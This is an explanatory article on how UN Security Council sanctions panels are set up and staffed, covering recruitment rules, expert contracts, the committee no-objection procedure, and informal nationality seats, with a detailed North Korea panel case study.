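# Who serves on UN sanctions panels: recruitment, nationality balance and technical expertise

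## What a UN sanctions panel is and who sits on it

A United Nations sanctions panel is a small group of outside experts, usually five to eight, who investigate breaches of one set of Security Council sanctions and report what they find. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto a resolution. The other ten members are elected for two-year terms. The Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Article 41 of the UN Charter, according to the United Nations' *Sanctions and Other Committees*. Most sanctions today are arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes. Haiti has been under all three since October 2022, and the Council renewed them for another year in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026).

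The Council delegates each sanctions regime to a committee of all fifteen members. The committee oversees the embargoes and asset freezes, rules on exemption requests and reviews the panel's reports (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). It decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Elected members usually chair the committees, but the permanent members must agree on who chairs which committee. In August 2026 the Council had still not settled that year's chairs, and whichever state held the monthly presidency was filling in.

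Within the Secretariat, the UN's own staff, one division of the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) recruits, manages and supports the panels, according to fact sheets from the United Nations (2023). The experts are consultants rather than staff, usually on one-year contracts, and they serve as individuals, even if they once worked for a government. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, wrote that the Council sets a panel's mandate, size and lifetime, the committee directs its work, and the Secretariat handles the administration. The Secretary-General appoints the members, and the committee has a say over each name. Some panels are called "groups of experts" but do essentially the same work.

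### Why the Council turned to outsiders

The Council sought expert advice on sanctions as early as 1963, when it requested a small group to study the situation in South Africa. The group recommended economic sanctions if South Africa failed to meet certain conditions, but it had no existing sanctions to monitor. The Council set up its first sanctions committee in 1968, for Rhodesia, and for a long time only committees of diplomats oversaw sanctions. In the 1990s the Council began imposing sanctions far more often, and diplomats in New York had little way of knowing, for example, what was landing on an airstrip in central Africa.

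The first modern example was the International Commission of Inquiry, which the Council set up in 1995 to look into reported breaches of the Rwandan arms embargo. The Council recommended that it consist of five to ten "impartial and internationally respected persons" with the right expertise. According to an account that Kapoor relays, an embargo that almost nobody had enforced then came under close watch, though this does not establish that fewer weapons arrived.

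The Angola panel had a larger effect on later panels. In 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the Angola sanctions committee, saw that states were barely enforcing the sanctions against UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement. He proposed two six-month panels to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Council created both and later merged them, and some former members of the Rwanda commission joined. In March 2000 the panel published a report naming those it held responsible for breaches, from private companies to sitting heads of state.

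Several of the African and European governments that the panel had named attacked its methods. The Council still used the format as a model, and soon created panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia and a body to monitor sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. In *United Nations expert panels*, Clément (2025) divides the history into three phases: recognition that sanctions did not work without monitoring, then the understanding that panels needed real powers to investigate, and later a concern with professional standards.

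### How a finding reaches the committee

In May 2026 the panel on Libya presented a report covering October 2024 to February 2026. The panel found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach of the arms embargo and held three individuals personally responsible for violations, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026).

If the panel's arms expert hears that a cargo plane has delivered drones to a Libyan faction, the expert looks for the flight in databases and public records, then writes to the state where the plane took off and to the company that operates it. The expert may also interview the people involved or travel to inspect the wreckage of a drone. Fieldwork can be dangerous. In 2017, two members of the group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo were murdered while investigating in the Kasai region.

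Panel experts cannot compel anyone to answer them, because panels have no subpoena or other judicial powers. The panel on North Korea reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to states had gone unanswered. Experts depend on what governments and private sources choose to hand over, so they need tact as well as technical skill.

If the evidence is sound, the expert drafts a passage and the other members of the panel debate it. Panels have no common rule on how much proof is enough. In 2006 a working group of the Council suggested that panels identify their sources where possible, corroborate findings through credible sources and give those accused a right of reply. It also suggested that panels describe their methods in their reports, which Kapoor found they have largely done. Practice still varies, and panels have disagreed about whether their members must reach consensus or whether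 a large majority is enough.

The report then goes to the committee or the Council. In May 2026, for instance, the panel on Yemen presented its midterm update to the committee by video link, answered questions and left the committee to consider what to do about its recommendations, as the United Nations' *Security Council 2140 Committee Considers Midterm Update of Panel of Experts* (2026) records. According to Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes*, the committee is responsible for acting on a report. In the Libyan example, the panel could propose adding the plane's owner to the sanctions list, but only the committee or the Council could add the name. They could also do nothing, and by several accounts that has been a common response.

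Panel members are immune from arrest while they work and from legal action over what they say and write on mission, and no state may lawfully seize their papers. Neither the committee nor any single government can order a panel to change its text, but governments do try to persuade panels to change it. A specialist whom Kapoor consulted called such pressure "common", particularly from the permanent members, and a panel may decide to soften or sharpen a passage because of it.

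A panel's power comes from naming violators publicly and being believed. In 2012 the group on the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of violating the arms embargo and linked it to the M23 rebels. Rwanda objected, but it had no seat on the Council and could not stop publication. The United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid to Rwanda. On other occasions, national prosecutors have used panel reports to help build criminal cases. These donors and prosecutors had no obligation to act, but they found the evidence good enough to act on, and that judgement depends partly on who gathered it.

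### The panels at the end of 2026

DPPA lists ten panels, groups and monitoring teams for 2026. Nine remain, because the one on Iran, which never had any members, lapsed in September when Russia and China vetoed its renewal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Kapoor also counted nine in June 2024, but that count included the panel on North Korea, which ended that year after a Russian veto, and left out the one on Haiti.

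| Panel | Experts | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Team on ISIL, Al-Qaida and the Taliban | 10 | New York |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 6 | Home |
| Libya | 6 | Home |
| Somalia (Al-Shabaab) | 6 | Nairobi |
| Yemen | 6 (4 until November 2026) | Home |
| Central African Republic | 5 | Home |
| South Sudan | 5 | Home |
| Sudan | 5 | Home |
| Haiti | No figure in either list | Probably home |

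The sizes are Kapoor's figures for June 2024, except for Yemen. In November 2026 the Council asked the Secretary-General to expand the Yemen panel from four experts to six, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026). "Home" means that the experts live wherever they lived before and travel for meetings and fieldwork. Haiti's entry is an inference from Kapoor's list, which accounts for all three of the groups that the United Nations placed in New York (two) and Nairobi (one) in 2023. The official list identifies two panels only by resolution number. For example, the "Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745" covers the Central African Republic, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Sanctions*.

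The Monitoring Team differs from the other panels in its work as well as its size. It studies how the threat from terrorist groups is changing and discusses with governments how they apply the sanctions at home. It does not publish assessments of individual states, so that governments will keep talking to it.

Excluding Haiti, the posts in the table total 49 worldwide. Funding is also modest. The United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee* transcript records that the Secretariat asked for $2.5 million for the Iran panel for 2026, to cover eight experts, three supporting posts and running costs. In the same debate, the Secretariat asked for about $22 million for the office of the UN envoy for Yemen.

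Panel posts can also go unfilled. In December 2025, one committee chair told the Council that a hold on nominations for the committee's panel had disrupted its work that year, according to the United Nations' *10069th Meeting (PM)*.

A panel lasts only as long as the Council keeps renewing it, typically once a year. In November 2026 the Council extended the Somalia panel to the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026). It extended the Sudan panel only until 11 January 2027, because members were still negotiating over the sanctions themselves. An expert who joins a panel on such terms may not know whether the job will exist in three months. Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026) reported that the United States wanted to widen the arms embargo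 from Darfur to the whole country and that Sudan was opposed.

### Four qualities that people confuse

People who argue about who should sit on a panel often confuse four qualities. Expertise means knowing the subject. Independence means taking no instructions from a government or anyone else. Impartiality means favouring no side. Representativeness means including nationals of the states concerned.

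A candidate can have technical expertise and come from a neutral country without being independent or impartial. Suppose Marta Kos, an invented candidate, is being considered as the arms expert on a panel that monitors an embargo on both sides in a civil war. She has twenty years' experience as a missile engineer and comes from a country with no part in the conflict. She may still clear every draft with her foreign ministry and hope that the rebels lose.

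Suppose instead that Kos is a retired schoolteacher with no engineering background and no ties to the ministry. She is independent because nobody instructs her, but she detests the rebels and chooses on her own to skip over any evidence against the government.

A panel member could also be impartial without being independent or technically expert, though this is a stranger case. Suppose Kos cannot recognise a guidance system and her ministry dictates what she writes, but her government has no stake in the war and its standing order is to treat both sides alike. She agrees with the order and follows it faithfully, so she favours no one.

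If a sanctions panel appoints an expert from the state that arms the rebels it is investigating, it gains a national of a state concerned. That may be all it gains if she knows nothing about missiles, takes calls from her government and shields the rebels.

The UN's rules are firmest on independence, and experts may neither seek nor accept instructions from a government. The rules also cover expertise by requiring the Secretariat to attach to each contract a technical evaluation that gives the basis for the choice. Impartiality has weaker support. One person Kapoor interviewed said that experts may step aside when a case touches their own state, but do not have to.

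Representativeness is the hardest to write into an expert's contract because it depends on the panel as a whole. The Secretariat says it is committed to geographic diversity, but that is a different aim, since five experts from five continents could include nobody from any state involved in the conflict. An expert's nationality can also persuade one government to trust a panel while making a rival government suspect that the expert is taking orders.

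## How experts are chosen and hired

The Secretariat finds, interviews and proposes panel members, and any of the fifteen governments on the sanctions committee can then reject a candidate. The UN Office of Human Resources' *Policy Guidelines for the recruitment and administration of Consultants Serving as Experts* (2023) sets out the rules. They took effect in April 2014, after internal auditors had pointed to years of ad hoc exemptions and waivers for panel members and asked for a comprehensive policy. The 2023 edition updated the living allowances and otherwise made editorial changes.

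The Secretary-General formally selects the experts in consultation with the committee, but in practice DPPA runs every stage except the last. One person Kapoor interviewed thought this gave the Secretariat considerable discretion over who serves.

### From the mandate to a shortlist

When the Council creates a panel, it normally fixes the number of experts, and DPPA decides their exact subjects after consulting Council members. DPPA then writes terms of reference for each post, listing what the expert must produce and the competencies interviewers will look for. The general template requires a university degree, at least seven years' relevant experience, long fieldwork in countries emerging from conflict and the ability to draft in English. The job notices that Kapoor examined generally required ten years' experience with an advanced degree, or twelve with a first degree.

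LeBrun and Rigual (2016), in *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*, drew on interviews with 17 current and former panel experts and found that an arms expert's terms of reference were more or less identical to those for every other post. If the notice does not specify whether the panel needs an expert in rifles or guided missiles, DPPA has little technical basis for preferring one applicant to another.

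UN rules require DPPA to advertise any consultancy of more than six months for at least seven working days. A specialist who has never thought of working for the UN could easily miss the notice. DPPA also writes to member states to ask for nominees, according to a 2018 internal audit that Kapoor cites, and it searches its pool of experts. Anyone may apply to join the pool, and governments, universities and non-governmental organisations may nominate people. A DPPA team screens the candidates, but a place in the pool does not guarantee a job. Before the pool existed, the Secretariat usually worked from names that governments had suggested.

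Personal contacts still matter. Many of the experts who spoke to LeBrun and Rigual were recruited outside the pool, some by word of mouth. The pool held few qualified arms experts, and they were sometimes busy elsewhere, occasionally on another panel. Kapoor notes that Council members also sometimes lobby discreetly for their own nationals.

DPPA draws up the shortlist. The guidelines put competence and merit first, but also require DPPA to make "every effort" to take geographical and gender balance into account. Some experts interviewed in 2015 thought the balance requirements shrank an already small pool. The Secretariat has reportedly found balance hard to achieve, and in 2020 women made up only 36% of the experts selected.

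### The interview and its critics

DPPA invites the shortlisted candidates to a competency-based interview, in which interviewers typically ask how they have handled particular situations. The interview is also meant to test their knowledge of the subject. DPPA then checks the references of anyone it may propose. The UN may end an expert's contract if it later learns of facts that would have ruled the expert out.

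The best-known criticism of the interviews comes from the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, which Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden launched in 2014. Its *Compendium* (2015) collects the views of diplomats, UN staff, panel experts and outsiders, and the organisers did not present it as a consensus. Some panel experts told the review that the interviewers were not qualified to judge candidates' expertise. They also complained that the Secretariat wrote the selection criteria without the committees, and so decided what sort of panel each committee would get. The same experts accepted that recent reforms had made selection more professional.

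The case for the Secretariat's method is that it treats candidates alike. DPPA assesses each one against competencies set in advance and must record the basis for its choice. Governments that contributed to the review similarly wanted appointments on merit, a consistent standard across panels and no conflicts of interest. The critics wanted committees to play a larger part, but some governments thought that the permanent members already had too much influence over selection. If committees wrote the criteria, those members would have another way to influence it.

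The interviewers' lack of technical knowledge matters more for some posts than for others. Several experts told LeBrun and Rigual that investigative, diplomatic and teamwork skills were the most important, and that a new member could learn some of the technical side on the job. An experienced UN official can probably judge those non-technical skills well enough. But one senior expert said that some panels need highly refined technical knowledge, while others need only a general ability to identify small arms. For a highly technical post, a generalist interviewer could easily pass a fluent candidate who does not know the subject.

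Adding a specialist to the interview panel would be an obvious remedy. Several of the experts wanted former sanctions panel members to help with hiring, and one thought DPPA should ideally interview five people for each post. The 2023 guidelines require neither. Former members would recognise a weak answer on a subject such as ammunition markings, though they might also favour people they already knew.

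When the Council renews a panel, serving experts go through a modified interview and compete with new candidates. This makes it easier to remove people who have done poor work, but some experts told the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions that it compromised their independence. The guidelines give some support to that worry, because they allow DPPA to draw on comments from the committee's chair and member states when it evaluates a serving expert. A government on the committee could therefore comment on the performance of an expert who has just accused it of shipping arms.

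### The no-objection procedure

After the interviews, the head of DPPA sends the committee a slate of proposed members. The committee's fifteen governments have until a deadline to object to any name. If none objects, the names pass without a vote, and no government has to declare its support for anyone. A single government can block a candidate for as long as it maintains its objection, and it does not have to give a reason.

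Suppose the slate for a five-member panel includes Marta Kos, a fictional missile engineer. Fourteen governments have no complaint and stay silent, but one objects on the last afternoon. The Secretariat must now persuade that government to change its mind or find another arms expert. The government does not have to give its reason, which could be doubts about her engineering, resentment of something she once wrote, or a wish to see one of its own nationals in the post.

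An objection can also be a hold on an appointment, which may only delay the decision. LeBrun and Rigual wrote that holds sometimes originate with states outside the Council. These states have no seat on the committee, so they would presumably need a member to act for them.

The committees decide by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto, even on procedural matters, according to the assessment report attached to *Identical letters dated 21 June 2017 from the Permanent Representative of Australia* (Bird, 2017). New Zealand proposed that the Council review the practice with a view to changing it. However, one of Kapoor's interviewees said that objections to panel appointments usually come from the permanent members. This single account is hard to check because the committees do not publish their exchanges about candidates.

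The procedure makes it hard for a government that has let a name pass to complain later that the UN imposed a hostile investigator on it. But the Secretariat cannot answer an objection that comes without reasons. DPPA can spend weeks on a careful competition and then lose its best candidate on grounds that may have nothing to do with merit.

Once the committee has cleared the names, the Secretary-General appoints the experts and sends the list to the Council's president. DPPA can complete the recruitment only after the Council has authorised the panel, and the mandate's end date is fixed, so the panel may lose a good deal of time before its experts are appointed. Some experts told LeBrun and Rigual that they had only seven or eight months to investigate. In some cases, late hiring made it almost impossible to deliver the midterm report on time.

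### Why the Secretary-General names the coordinator

The Secretary-General chooses the panel's coordinator from the experts the committee has already approved. The committee has no formal say in this choice, which the UN Office of Human Resources calls the Secretary-General's "sole prerogative". A government that wants to stop someone from becoming coordinator therefore has to keep that person off the panel.

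The coordinator plans the panel's investigations, signs its letters, checks the quality of its reports and is its only spokesperson. According to Kapoor, the role exists partly to make panels less dependent on their committees and the committees' chairs. Letting the committee choose the coordinator would work against that purpose. The guidelines do not explain why the committee does not make the choice, but if it chose by its usual methods, any member could hold up the panel's work until it got the person it wanted.

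The arrangement brings coordinators closer to the Secretariat, because on this part of the job they take guidance from the committee's secretary, who is a UN official. Experts who already thought the Secretariat had too much power over recruitment might doubt that this increases independence.

There may also be few volunteers for coordinator, as LeBrun and Rigual found that experts rarely seek the job. Coordinators continue their own investigations and receive only modest extra pay, though one expert estimated that coordination could take 40% or more of their time. Some experts also complained that coordinators had no terms of reference of their own, but the 2023 guidelines include a generic set, which requires experience managing teams.

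### Contract, pay and immunities

Panel experts are consultants, so the UN's staff salary scales and benefits do not apply to them. Their total length of service is capped. The main terms in the 2023 guidelines are as follows.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Monthly fee | Depends on the level and complexity of the work and the expert's specialisation and experience |
| Increase in fee | Possible after 12 months' service, but never automatic |
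| Living allowance (from March 2023) | $6,600 a month in New York, $4,800 in Nairobi |
| Time off | 15 working days on full fee for each 12 months of service |
| Flights | Economy class, whatever the length of the journey |
| Insurance | The expert's own responsibility |
| Later UN employment | No professional staff post for six months after leaving |

The guidelines contain no fee figures. They refer to the bands in a 2013 administrative instruction, under which the UN should pay "the minimum amount necessary to obtain the services required". The Secretariat requested $2.5 million for the Iran panel for 2026, which gives a very loose upper limit on fees. Divided among eight experts, that is about $26,000 each a month, but the money also had to cover support posts and running costs, so actual fees must have been well below that.

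Experts on the same panel can earn different amounts. Kapoor reports that the UN's internal auditors, who examined DPPA's support for panels in 2018, found unequal pay even among experts with comparable qualifications and experience. The audit produced eleven "important" recommendations and no "critical" ones, according to the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Audit reports*. The rules make such pay gaps likely. If the UN must pay the least that will secure each person's services, a candidate leaving a well-paid job can hold out for more than an equally good candidate who is not. Discretionary increases can then widen the gap.

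The UN pays the living allowance to experts it has moved beyond commuting distance of their homes. It halves the allowance if an expert has free lodging, owns a home in the city or cannot produce proof of rent. One author whom Kapoor cites suggested that the New York allowance reflects the higher status of the panels based there, but a specialist she consulted attributed it to the cost of living. The specialist's explanation fits the guidelines better, because the UN also pays an allowance in Nairobi and reviews both rates against an index of local prices and housing costs.

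Consultants have no right to paid leave, so the UN gives panel experts "authorised breaks" instead. These are similar to paid leave in that the fee continues for up to 15 working days and the living allowance for up to 21 calendar days. An expert who takes 20 working days off loses five days' fee, or about 23% of a month's pay. An expert based in New York also loses $220 of allowance for each calendar day beyond the 21. Experts cannot carry unused days into a new contract or exchange them for cash, and if the contract ends before 12 months of service, the UN takes back what it paid for any breaks.

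Panel members have immunity while they work because they are legally "experts on mission" under a 1946 convention, which also protects their baggage from seizure. The immunity exists for the UN's benefit, not the expert's, and the Secretary-General must waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Experts travel with a certificate stating that they are on UN business instead of the UN's own passport, the *laissez-passer*, and the certificate may carry less weight with border officers.

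### The dispute over whether these terms deter candidates

Some experts argued in the chapter *Supporting sanctions infrastructure* of the 2015 report that the contract made it harder for the UN to attract highly qualified people in very competitive fields. One submission described their travel conditions as "the worst of anyone engaged by the United Nations", although the UN was sending them to some of the most dangerous places in the world. They had no medical cover, and the UN could charge them for their own evacuation. Another submission to the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions pointed out that UN staff who accompanied a panel into the field travelled on better terms than the experts they were supporting.

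The Secretariat replied that this was not its experience and that all of the more than 70 expert posts were filled. But the experts had claimed that the best people were going elsewhere, which could be true even if every post was filled. Testing the claim would require knowing who had turned down an offer or decided not to apply, and neither side produced figures on this.

LeBrun and Rigual's interviews, most of them from the second half of 2015, added detail. The experts thought that several things put off senior specialists:

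- pay below what they could earn elsewhere
- no security guarantees or specialised insurance
- no holiday pay or pension contributions
- short mandates, with little notice of renewal

This is plausible, but it comes from 17 people who had all taken the job. They could report what they disliked about it and what colleagues had told them, but they could not show how many others had stayed away or why. A senior engineer might turn down a panel post because of the pay, or because it involves a year's work in a war zone, a danger that a better contract would not remove.

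The UN's own rules partly support the experts' case. Consultants can normally serve for only 24 months in any 36, and the UN Office of Human Resources justifies a longer limit for panel members partly by citing "the limited pool of qualified candidates". The shortage could have other causes, such as the demand for unusual combinations of skills. But it still makes the Secretariat's reply less reassuring, because the UN could fill every post and still have had few qualified candidates to choose from.

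The 2015 review recommended that the Council ask for new options for appointing and supporting experts, with conditions good enough to attract and keep the best. It also recommended that DPPA's predecessor and the UN's personnel office consult the experts about their terms. Neither recommendation was binding. According to Bird's 2017 report, one permanent member rejected the entire review, arguing that a Council working group had already dealt with the relevant issues in 2006. Eight years after the experts complained, the guidelines still provided only economy-class travel and left them to arrange their own insurance.

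## Seats held by custom for certain nationalities

Formally, no state is entitled to a seat on a sanctions panel. The rules put merit first, with due regard for geography and gender, and citizens of every UN member state are eligible, as Kapoor notes. For example, the United Nations (2025) sent a note inviting the missions of all member states to recommend people for posts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo group that would fall vacant that August.

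On some panels, however, nationals of the same states get a place every time. These places are informal seats, reserved by custom rather than by any written rule. Nobody publishes a list of them, so the evidence is mostly the record of who held which post over the years. For the panel on North Korea, there is also a leaked document in which diplomats discussed the custom openly.

### The first North Korea slate

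In June 2009, after a North Korean nuclear test, the Council asked the Secretary-General to create a panel of up to seven experts for one year. In a confidential cable to Washington dated 10 August 2009, the US mission to the UN described how the members were chosen (USUN New York, *DPRK*, 2009). WikiLeaks later published the cable.

The slate filled all seven posts with one expert from each permanent member, one from Japan and one from South Korea, leaving none for the other 185 countries then in the UN. The US diplomats wrote that the Secretariat usually chose panel members mainly for their expertise, but that all seven states had insisted on a place on the North Korea panel because of the issue's "unique politics".

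The veto explains only part of this. Japan was an elected member of the Council in 2009 and could have blocked a slate in the committee. South Korea was not on the Council, and presumably got its seat because its allies on the committee wanted it to have one. The custom on this panel therefore depended on a state's stake in the problem and its alliances, as well as its formal powers.

Most of the seven had relevant experience. Victor Comras, the American finance expert, had led the State Department's trade control and sanctions programmes for nearly a decade and had served on the UN team monitoring Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Erik Marzolf of France, the missile expert, had represented the French defence ministry at meetings of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate limits on missile exports. Xiaohong Dang of China, the export control expert, was head of a customs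 inspection department. David Birch of the United Kingdom, the expert on the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, had worked in the UN's branch on those weapons.

Masahiko Asada of Japan, whose name appears in the cable as "Mashiko Asado", had chaired a committee studying non-proliferation policy before he took the nuclear post. South Korea's Young-wan Song, a former director-general in the foreign ministry, covered regional issues. Alexander Vilnin of Russia was less closely matched to his post, since he was to cover customs but worked in a department for security affairs and disarmament. The cable has only a line or two on each person, so Vilnin may have had customs experience that the diplomats left out.

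A reserved seat can thus go to a well-qualified person, especially when the state has a large civil service to draw on, but the custom disadvantages candidates from everywhere else. If Marta Kos, the invented missile engineer from a neutral country, had applied in 2009, she would not have been chosen even if she were the best missile specialist in the world and had interviewed brilliantly, because the missile post was going to a French national and the other six posts were going to six other nationalities.

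The seven states could have made a practical case for the arrangement. The United States, Japan and South Korea watch North Korea's weapons programmes closely, while China and Russia border the country and can see much of its trade. A panel cannot compel anyone to hand over information, so it benefits from members who know whom to ask in those governments. A government may also find it harder to dismiss a report that its own national helped to write. The case for seating such experts does not depend wholly on whether they act independently.

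### The objection and the bargain

Mexico and Costa Rica, then elected members of the Council, argued in the committee that a panel drawn only from these seven states undermined the UN's commitment to fair geographic representation. Privately they hinted that they would block any slate made up only of "the most interested states". They also encouraged Burkina Faso, Libya and Uganda to make the same argument. The five governments made up a third of the committee, though under the no-objection procedure any one of them could have blocked the slate.

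The Secretariat would not proceed until it was clear that nobody would object, and approval stalled from the middle of July. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea then offered to address geographic balance on other panels in exchange for keeping their places on the North Korea panel. In particular, they encouraged Mexico and Costa Rica to put forward a Latin American for the panel on Sudan, whose contracts were due for renewal in September. Burkina Faso, Libya and Uganda also accepted this.

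The Secretariat circulated the slate on 3 August with a five-day deadline. No government objected, and on 7 August the names passed unchanged.

Every member of a sanctions committee can block a name, but some are better placed to do so often. Mexico and Costa Rica could have blocked the slate, just as the United States or China could, but they settled for a promise about a different panel. The permanent members had more to offer because they sit on every sanctions committee every year, while Costa Rica was due to leave the Council that December. An elected member that blocks a panel also has to explain why sanctions on a state that has just tested a nuclear weapon are going unmonitored.

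The bargain also disadvantaged the Sudan panel by making a place on it compensation for a dispute over the Korea panel, before anyone had considered which subjects the Sudan panel needed to cover or who was available. The Secretariat would still have had to find someone qualified, but it would have had to choose from Latin America alone.

The promise may never have been kept. Lewis wrote in *DPRK Panel of Experts* (July 2012) that, as far as he could tell, no Latin American had received a place on the Sudan panel, and that it was unclear whether the two governments had negotiated something else. There had been openings on the panel, since the United Nations' list of appointments shows four experts in December 2009 and a fifth in March 2010, but the list doesn't give their nationalities. The promise was weak from the start, because China and Russia were not among the five states that made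 it and either could have objected to the candidate.

All of this comes from the account of one government, which was a party to the deal. Lewis relied on the same cable and so does not independently confirm the deal. The evidence for who sat on the panel is much stronger, because later membership lists match the account.

The dispute also delayed the panel. After the slate was approved, the Secretariat still had to settle contracts and salaries and find offices in New York, which it expected to take until late August or early September. By then, about eleven weeks of the panel's one-year mandate would have passed. The US mission did not expect the panel to be ready in time to deliver the interim report due on 12 September.

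The Secretariat was inclined to make Birch the coordinator because of what it saw as the British expert's "political neutrality". Britain was a permanent member of the Security Council and a close ally of the United States, but most of the alternatives looked less neutral. The United States, Japan and South Korea were North Korea's main adversaries, and China and Russia were its neighbours and traditional partners. Once the seven states had divided up the posts, the Secretariat could choose only the British or the French expert if it wanted a coordinator who looked neutral. Birch's earlier work for the UN may have tipped the balance, though the cable does not mention it as a reason.

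### From seven posts to eight

A single slate could be a one-off deal, so the case for a custom depends on who replaced the people who left. The table combines the 2009 slate with the list Lewis published in July 2012 and the list in Guterres (2017), *Letter dated 24 April 2017 from the Secretary-General*.

| Nationality | August 2009 | July 2012 | April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Xiaohong Dang: export control, nuclear items | Xiaodong Xue: export control, nuclear materials | Jiahu Zong: other weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms |
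| France | Erik Marzolf: missile technology | Erik Marzolf: missile technology | Benoît Camguilhem: missiles and other technologies |
| Japan | Masahiko Asada: nuclear issues | Katsuhisa Furukawa: nuclear issues | Maiko Takeuchi: nuclear issues |
| Russia | Alexander Vilnin: customs | Alexander Vilnin: customs | Dmitry Kiku: customs and export controls |
| South Korea | Young-wan Song: regional issues | Duk Ho Moon: proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | Jong Kwon Youn: non-proliferation, procurement and trade |
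| United Kingdom | David Birch: proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | John Everard: regional questions (coordinator) | Hugh Griffiths: air transport (coordinator) |
| United States | Victor Comras: finance | William Newcomb: finance | Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt: finance and economics |
| South Africa | None | None | Neil Watts: maritime transport |

Five of the seven places changed hands between 2009 and 2012, and all seven did between 2012 and 2017. In each of those twelve cases, the person on the later list came from the same country as the person on the earlier one. Merit alone is very unlikely to explain all twelve, although it would naturally produce some continuity, since Japan, for instance, has many nuclear specialists.

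The British and South Korean places also seem to have been reserved for those governments first, with subjects then chosen to suit the experts who filled them. In 2009 the British expert covered weapons proliferation and the South Korean covered regional issues. By 2012 the two countries' experts had swapped subjects, but both countries still had a place. If the Secretariat had filled each post by finding the best person for the subject, there would have been no particular reason for both countries to keep their places.

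Other posts on the North Korea panel stayed with one nationality. In all three lists, a French national covered missiles, a Japanese national covered nuclear issues, a Russian covered customs and an American covered finance. This may reflect what each government was good at, or what it most wanted to watch.

The coordinator was British in both 2012 and 2017. If the Secretariat followed its inclination in 2009, the first coordinator was British too. This might be a second custom, or equally the result of repeating the same process of elimination with the same seven nationalities.

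By April 2017 the panel had grown to eight members. The seven states in the original group held seven of the seats, which left one for the UN's other 186 member states. That seat went to Neil Watts of South Africa, who covered maritime transport.

Guterres did not explain the choice in his letter. One possible reason is regional balance. Lewis had noted that both African and Latin American countries disliked the panel's make-up, and appointing an African expert met at least half of that complaint. The other possible reason is expertise, because none of the seven posts in 2012 was defined by shipping. Both may have applied, since the Council could have wanted a shipping expert and the Secretariat could have looked for one outside the usual seven states. The list does not show how much each reason counted. But none of the seven had to give anything up for South Africa to get a place, and Latin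 America, which had led the protest in 2009, still had nobody on the panel.

Enlarging a panel is the easiest way to satisfy governments that feel left out, because nobody loses a post. But a larger panel costs more and its members find it harder to agree on a text, so the Council cannot keep adding seats indefinitely. Enlargement also does little for someone like Kos, because the only place open to people from her country in 2017 was for an expert in ships.

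*Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the panel still had eight members when it ended in April 2024. Russia vetoed the renewal, and its ambassador complained that the panel served Western approaches. An informal seat may help win a government's initial consent to a panel, but it did not keep Russia from later withdrawing its consent.

### Where the custom is weaker

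The panel that monitored sanctions on Iran from 2010 to 2015 followed much the same pattern as the North Korea panel and also had eight members. In 2013 they came from the five permanent members, Germany, Japan and Nigeria. Germany could clearly claim to be one of the most interested states because it had been negotiating with Iran alongside the permanent members. Nigeria held roughly the same position as South Africa on the North Korea panel, as the only member from outside the major powers and their close partners.

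Both panels dealt with nuclear programmes that all five permanent members regarded as a direct concern. The panels on African conflicts look quite different. In March 2025 the Secretary-General appointed four experts to the panel on Libya, from Algeria, Austria, China and Morocco (Guterres, 2025, *Letter dated 18 March 2025 from the Secretary-General*). He later added experts from Guinea and Iraq (Guterres, 2025, *Letter dated 5 June 2025 from the Secretary-General*). Only one of the six, the Chinese arms expert, came from a permanent member. The coordinator was Moroccan.

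In July 2025, the panel on South Sudan had four experts, from Ghana, Lebanon, Norway and Russia, and a fifth was still to be appointed (Guterres, 2025, *Letter dated 1 July 2025 from the Secretary-General*). Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council with a national among the four, and the coordinator was Norwegian.

No permanent member had a national on both panels, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States had nobody on either. Four of the five had no national on the Libya panel, although several of them had intervened or backed a side there. The permanent members probably have no standing claim to a place on every panel and do not insist on one when the stakes are lower for them. Kapoor's account of discreet lobbying fits this pattern better than the open demands of 2009 do. A government that lobbies for its national and loses still has other ways to influence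 the panel, including its right to object to any other candidate.

To tell whether a seat belongs to a nationality, one has to compare its successive holders. For the Yemen panel, the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 May 2022 from the Secretary-General* (2022) lists an Indian, Debi Prasad Dash, as finance expert. The United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) lists Dash as coordinator, alongside an Egyptian expert on regional affairs and a Belgian expert on arms. In Guterres's *Letter dated 17 March 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), the finance expert and coordinator is another Indian, Lipika Majumdar Roy Choudhury, and the regional expert is another Egyptian.

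So two of the three posts went to a compatriot of the previous holder, and neither India nor Egypt is a permanent member. The Egyptian case may not need a custom to explain it, because a post on Yemen's regional affairs favours someone who speaks Arabic and knows the neighbouring governments, and Egypt is the most populous Arab country. Being Indian has no such connection with tracing the finances of an armed group in Yemen. But this was only one handover, and India may have put forward a strong second candidate, perhaps with the first one's recommendation. Two Indian experts in a row are much weaker evidence of a custom than twelve successions on the North Korea panel.

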